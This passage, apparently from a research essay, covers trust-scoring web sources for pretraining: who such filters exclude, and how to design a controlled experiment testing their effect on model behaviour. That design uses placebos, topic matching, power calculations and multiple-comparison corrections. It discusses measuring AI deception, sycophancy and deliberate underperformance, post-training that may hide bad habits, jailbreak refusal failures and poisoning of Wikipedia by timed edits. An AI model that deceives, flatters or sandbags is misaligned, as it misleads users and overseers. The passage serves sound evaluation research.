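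Some of this exclusion happens before any scoring. Baack reports that Common Crawl favours well-linked domains, which makes it less likely to include those of digitally marginalised communities. About half the addresses in each crawl are ones it has fetched before. Common Crawl's servers are in the United States, so a site with several languages may send them the English version. A developer who then scores domains by their links penalises the same communities again.

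The loss matters most in languages with little text. After filtering, Bergmanis and colleagues had 397 billion tokens of English but only 9.8 billion of Latvian and 0.3 billion of Irish. They partly made up for the shortage by training on the Irish text about 2.3 times. If a trust filter removed half of the Irish text, they would have to use the rest about 4.6 times to train on the same amount. They think a model becomes more likely to memorise documents at three or four repetitions.

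Wikipedias in small languages are also easier to manipulate. Carlini and colleagues found that 22 of the 35 non-English Wikipedias they studied were more exposed to timed edits than the English one, with an estimated 25.3 per cent of articles exposed in one of them. Datasets in these languages often rely heavily on Wikipedia, which a trust score would not filter out.

Filters for propaganda can also remove first-hand accounts. Bergmanis and colleagues justify their extra filtering of Russian text by citing the scale of the state's manipulation of the web. But a filter for topics such as war and LGBT people would remove a Russian soldier's honest diary, or a gay man's account of his life in Moscow, if the sorting program assigned it to one of those topics. Writing in dialect is probably at risk too, because quality filters favour edited prose. The study of American school newspapers gives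 some support for this, since it found lower scores in poorer and more rural areas, but it did not measure dialect.

Excluding such writers can make manipulation easier. Alyukov and colleagues recommend more support for reliable reporting on neglected topics, so that chatbots can find better sources than Pravda. A filter that removes unrated local outlets instead leaves less of this reporting in the training data. If a blog has the only honest account of an event, removing it leaves nothing to counter false accounts published later.

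One remedy is to abstain from scoring unrated text and leave it to other filters. This protects small outlets at little expense, but it also lets in the fake think tank. As a compromise, the developer could hold back text from any domain less than a year old. That would keep a nine-day flood out of the next model, but it would also exclude a new newspaper for its first year, even if no one else covers its town.

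Appeals would let a publisher correct a bad rating, but the developer would have to publish the scores and employ people who can read the languages concerned. If one in a thousand of the 33.1 million domains in the August 2026 crawl appealed, and each case took two hours, the work would keep about 37 people busy for a year. Propagandists would appeal too, and a successful appeal could only affect the next model. Baack proposes that AI companies support independent organisations to filter Common Crawl openly and accountably. Such an organisation could hear each appeal once for many developers, although its mistakes would affect all of them.

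Scoring each page separately would let a developer keep an honest post from a badly rated platform and remove a planted article from a well-rated one. At an assumed price of a hundredth of a cent per page, scoring the 9.7 billion documents that remained in the Olmo 3 pipeline would cost $970,000. Getting accurate labels for text in Irish or Latgalian is harder, because a classifier trained on English news may label text as unreliable when its style is only unfamiliar. Ferentinos and colleagues suggest checking claims about sub-Saharan Africa with local fact-checkers such as Africa Check, and say that developers who rely on such work should consider paying for it. Every language would need its own checkers, and the smallest languages may not have any yet.

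## Testing whether trust scoring changes a model's behaviour

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that scores sources for trust, uses the scores to train a language model, and measures the model's behaviour after post-training, though several studies do part of this.

In *Hubs or Fringes*, Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026) selected pretraining text by where its website sits in Common Crawl's link graph. They scored each site by how often it falls on the shortest path between other sites, then trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on different mixtures. Training on an equal mixture of text from central and peripheral sites gave an average score of 41.4 per cent on 23 tests of ability, compared with 39.8 per cent for a random selection. But Facebook was among the most central sites, so the score measures connections rather than reliability. The tests also did not cover the models'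 conduct.

*Not All Contexts Are Equal* (2024) fine-tuned models on documents labelled for credibility, then tested how well they answered questions when the prompt mixed good and bad documents. It did not test how the models treat people. *Building Safer AI from the Ground Up*, a blog post, proposes removing or rewriting deceptive text before pretraining, but its author did not train a model to test the idea.

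A proper test could reuse much of the design of Tice et al. and O'Brien et al., who pretrained otherwise identical models on different selections of text.

### Counting before training

A team can first count how much bad conduct comes from sites at each level of trust. It could start from the method in *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), which scored the toxicity of about eight million English web pages that people had linked to on Reddit, and matched the news sites among them with factuality ratings. The team would also need to measure flattery and deceit, and to count readers' comments separately from articles.

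The count can't settle the matter, because polite falsehoods might affect conduct too, as the false but harmless answers did in *Knowingly Wrong*.

### Nine training sets

The team needs to compare trust scores with other ways of choosing text.

| Score | What it is for |
|---|---|
| None | Shows how the model behaves without any intervention |
| Trust score of the domain | The method under test |
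| Quality score | Shows whether selecting good writing has the same effect |
| Content-harm score | Shows whether it is better to look for bad conduct directly |
| Trust scores shuffled among domains | A placebo, with the same scores attached to the wrong websites |

The team uses each of the four scores once to remove text and once to label it. With the unscored text, that makes nine training sets. All four filters should remove the same share of tokens, such as the lowest-scoring tenth, because a cut-off of 0.5 means something different on each scale.

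The shuffle should give every page on a website the same wrong score. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* found that between 43 and 62 per cent of the variation in classifier scores lies between websites, so pages from one site tend to resemble each other. A page-by-page shuffle would remove a few pages from every site, whereas the trust filter removes whole sites, and that difference alone could affect the model. The team should also exchange scores only between domains of similar size, and make a new shuffle for each training run. Otherwise, one shuffle that happened to remove a large abusive forum would make the placebo look effective in every run.

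Most domains have no rating, so the team could build its first training sets entirely from rated ones. This would give trust scoring the best chance of showing an effect, but the result would apply mainly to news.

### Keeping subject matter equal

A trust filter that removes sellers of fake cures also removes text about health. The resulting model might give bad medical advice less often because it learned less about medicine. To rule this out, researchers have to replace the removed text with health text from sources that pass the filter.

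Wettig and colleagues' labels divide web text into 576 groups by topic and format. If, for example, the trust filter removes 40 million of the 100 million tokens from health forums, the team adds 40 million tokens from other health forums that pass the filter. The replacements need to match in format as well as topic because the two are nearly independent, with a normalised mutual information of about 0.10 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). O'Brien and colleagues similarly replaced the biology documents they had removed with others that contained suspicious keywords but that their classifier had approved.

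The first experiment should also use only one language, because filtering a mixed collection with the DCLM quality classifier would largely select by language. *Host-Aware Web Crawling* reports that the classifier's median score was 0.0005 for English websites and 0.29 for websites in other languages.

If a trust filter improves conduct mainly by removing quarrelsome forums, matching puts other forums back and hides the benefit. A developer can test whether the filter works in practice by adding a tenth training set with the trust filter and no matching. The matched version shows whether the trustworthiness of the sites matters by itself.

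### Testing at three points

The team then tests each base model, gives them all the same post-training, and tests them again as finished assistants and after further fine-tuning. The last test shows whether post-training removed a bad behaviour or only hid it.

Models differ in how much bad fine-tuning data it takes to change their behaviour. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), replacing 1 per cent of ordinary fine-tuning data with bad examples reduced one Qwen model's honesty score by 25 per cent. A Llama model of similar size showed no clear increase in deception until the share reached about 30 per cent. The team should test several shares of bad examples, including zero, because a single share might corrupt every model or none.

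Models trained with trust labels also need to be tested with a high trust label in the prompt, with a low one, and with no label. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) swapped "high" and "low" reliability labels on pieces of evidence without changing the text or the sources' names. In 49 of 50 comparisons, the models changed their confidence and their decisions about searching further as expected, so they were evidently using the labels. The same swap would show whether an assistant's behaviour depends on the label. The result without a label matters most because most users will not supply one.

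### What to measure

| Outcome | A suitable test |
|---|---|
| Factual error | Questions about claims made on the removed sites, and about unrelated subjects |
| Toxicity | Human ratings of replies to both friendly and hostile messages |
| Sycophancy | Huang and Cai's measure of capitulation |
| Deception | Whether the model misleads a user about something it demonstrably knows |
| Capability | Standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions |
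| Recognition | Whether the model can identify abuse, flattery and deceit in a text |

A false answer may be a factual error rather than deception, as when an assistant recommends a useless herb because it learned that the herb works. To test for deception, the team first has to establish that the model has learned the correct answer, then give the model a reason to hide it.

Base models often don't answer questions properly, so the team can test their beliefs by comparing the probabilities they give to a true and a false continuation of the same sentence, as *Layer of Truth* (2025) does. The belief tests that Slocum and colleagues used would add evidence about whether the finished assistant acts on a false claim.

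The recognition test matters because a model that has never read a scam may fail to warn a user about one. *Building Safer AI* accepts this as a possible drawback of removing deceptive text. *The SMeL Test* includes a harder task, in which a model must summarise a subject from a reliable source and ignore an unreliable one. When the unreliable source was Reddit, it still influenced 57 to 87 per cent of the summaries by four commercial models. Small experimental models might fail nearly every time, so they would need an easier version of the task.

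People should check a sample of an automatic judge's ratings. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how often safety-trained models failed to refuse harmful requests in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. Their average estimate was 52.8 per cent using an automatic judge, but 27.8 per cent after they corrected it using human labels. An error of that size would hide most of the effects we might expect from trust scoring, unless it were the same for every training set.

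### How many responses

Suppose the ordinary assistant insults users in 10 per cent of its replies to hostile messages, and the team wants to detect a fall to 7 per cent. It chooses a 5 per cent risk of announcing a difference that doesn't exist and an 80 per cent chance, called the power, of detecting one that does. The number of responses needed from each arm (each training set) is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

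where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level and 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. With these rates,

n = 7.85 × (0.0900 + 0.0651) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,350.

*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, includes a calculation of this kind.

The 1,350 responses have to be independent. Five rewordings of one question tend to get similar answers, so they give less information than five different questions. If the correlation between those answers is 0.5, the team needs 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times as many responses, or about 4,060 responses to 812 questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for clustered data like this. It also recommends paired comparisons, in which every model answers the same questions, so that differences in difficulty largely cancel out. Many evaluations skip these steps. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition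 Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60 per cent too small.

### How many training runs

A difference in behaviour between one model trained on filtered text and one trained on ordinary text may be due to chance, however many responses are collected from each. A random seed determines a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data, so two runs on identical text can produce models that behave differently. In *ufakzeka-1* (2026), a report on a small Turkish model, three versions trained on identical data deflected 4.2, 8.8 and 9.1 per cent of users' questions. If a researcher had trained the first version on filtered text and the second on ordinary text, they might have credited the filter with halving the rate.

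Chang and colleagues measured this variation on a larger scale. They pretrained three models on each of 25 collections of text, then post-trained each one with two different seeds, which made 150 models. The choice of text explained 49 per cent of the variation in how often the models failed to refuse, the pretraining run 32 per cent and the post-training seed 19 per cent. Repeating only the post-training, which takes less compute, would therefore leave out the larger source of random variation. When they compared two collections using one model from each, they ranked them in the wrong order 23.4 per cent of the time.

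Using the same seed for every training set does not solve the problem of variation between runs. Chang and colleagues repeated a pretraining run with its original seed and compared which requests each model failed to refuse. The new model matched the original only slightly better than a model trained with a different seed did.

Tice and colleagues trained one model on each training set, because each run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a chip for training AI. Their error bars cover different wordings of the prompt, so they don't show how much results would vary between training runs. The team cites evidence that training is fairly stable across random seeds. *PolyPythias* (2025) partly supports this, since training mostly went the same way across nine new seeds at each of five model sizes, with some outlier runs. But it measured abilities and language learning, which may vary less between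 runs than refusals or insults do. One run per training set may be enough to detect an effect as large as the one Tice and colleagues found, but not a fall from 10 to 7 per cent.

The number of runs for each training set is approximately

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ² + 0.57) / 3² + 1.

σ is the standard deviation between runs, in percentage points, 0.57 is the remaining uncertainty from asking each model 1,350 questions, 3 is the difference to detect, and the final 1 corrects for the small number of runs.

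| Standard deviation between runs | Runs for each training set |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 4 |
| 2 points | 9 |
| 3 points | 18 |

In Chang and colleagues' study, a single model had a standard error of 3.44 points, with a failure rate near 50 per cent by their judge's scoring. The variation would probably be smaller at rates near 10 per cent, perhaps about 2 points. If so, the team would need nine runs, or eight if it could ask each model an unlimited number of questions.

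Ignoring variation between training runs produces many false positives. Suppose the filter has no effect, the average rate is 10 per cent with or without it, and the rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. A researcher who compares one model from each training set, with 1,350 responses from each, would find a significant difference about 46 per cent of the time.

Training nine models on each of the nine training sets takes 81 pretraining runs, which is practical only with small models. If compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, a one-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens needs about 530 H100 hours. All 81 runs together would use about as much compute as two of Tice and colleagues' runs, not counting post-training and testing. But models this small may be incapable of planned deception. The team would have to test for planned deception in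 larger models, where they could do only a few runs and detect only large effects.

### Reading the results

The team should choose its main comparison in advance. Testing eight interventions against the unscored text, on four kinds of bad behaviour at three stages, makes 96 comparisons, and about five would look significant by chance if none of the interventions worked. The most important comparison is between trust-based removal and the placebo, in finished assistants. For four behaviours, a standard correction called Holm's method requires the strongest result to have a p-value below 0.0125 instead of 0.05. If runs vary by 2 points, this raises the number of runs needed for each of the two training sets from nine to about 13.

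| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Factual errors fall under the trust filter but not the placebo, and conduct stays the same | The scores improve accuracy only |
| Toxicity falls equally under the trust filter and the placebo | The ratings did not cause the fall; removing and replacing any set of websites would have done as much |
| Toxicity falls more under the trust filter than the placebo, and further still under the harm filter | Unreliable sites are more abusive, but looking for abuse directly works better |
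| Conduct improves in the base model but not in the assistant | Post-training cancels the benefit |
| The assistants behave alike until further fine-tuning, then the trust-filtered one behaves better | Post-training had only hidden a habit that the filter prevented |
| Toxicity and the ability to recognise abuse both fall | The model has become politer but less useful for moderation |
| Conduct improves only without matching for topic and format | The change in subject matter explains the improvement |
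| A labelled model behaves better only with a high trust label in the prompt | It has learned to respond to a request, and ordinary users would not benefit |
| Real and shuffled labels raise capability equally | Marking which pages belong together helps, whatever the rating |
| Even the harm filter changes nothing | The test may be too weak to detect an effect |

Trust scoring may have an effect even if the test result is not statistically significant. If the estimated fall in toxicity is 1.5 points, with a margin of error of 3 points, the true effect could be anywhere from a fall of 4.5 points to a rise of 1.5. To claim that the effect is negligible, the team has to decide beforehand what counts as negligible, say less than 1 point in either direction, and show that the whole range lies within that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument* also recommends comparing two samples from the same model,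 which should show no difference, and including a change with a known effect, which the test should detect.

### Common errors

Judging only the base model is probably the most tempting mistake, because it saves the cost of post-training. In the 4chan experiment, it would have meant choosing the wrong training data.

Another mistake is to score a model's output with the classifier that filtered its training text. Suppose 10 per cent of a model's replies are insulting and the classifier detects four in five of them, missing those that are politely worded. Filtering might reduce the detected insults from 8 per cent of replies to 1 per cent but leave the undetected ones at 2 per cent. Measured by the classifier, insults would fall by 88 per cent, but the true fall would be 70 per cent, from 10 per cent of replies to 3. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) filtered training text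 with Perspective API but also had people evaluate the results. A test of trust scoring has a similar problem if it measures factual errors with questions from the same fact-checkers whose ratings determined which sites to remove.

Reporting one average for all behaviours can hide the answer to the main question, as in this invented example.

| Behaviour | Ordinary assistant | Trust-filtered assistant |
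|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 20% | 18% |
| Toxicity | 10% | 4% |
| Sycophancy | 30% | 35% |
| Deception | 12% | 13% |
| Average | 18% | 17.5% |

The average barely changed, even though the filter made the assistant much less abusive and more inclined to flatter. Even a measure of one behaviour may need to be split up. The test in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* produces a single total for deception that includes sycophancy, deliberately poor performance and evasive answers, and a filter might change each of these differently.
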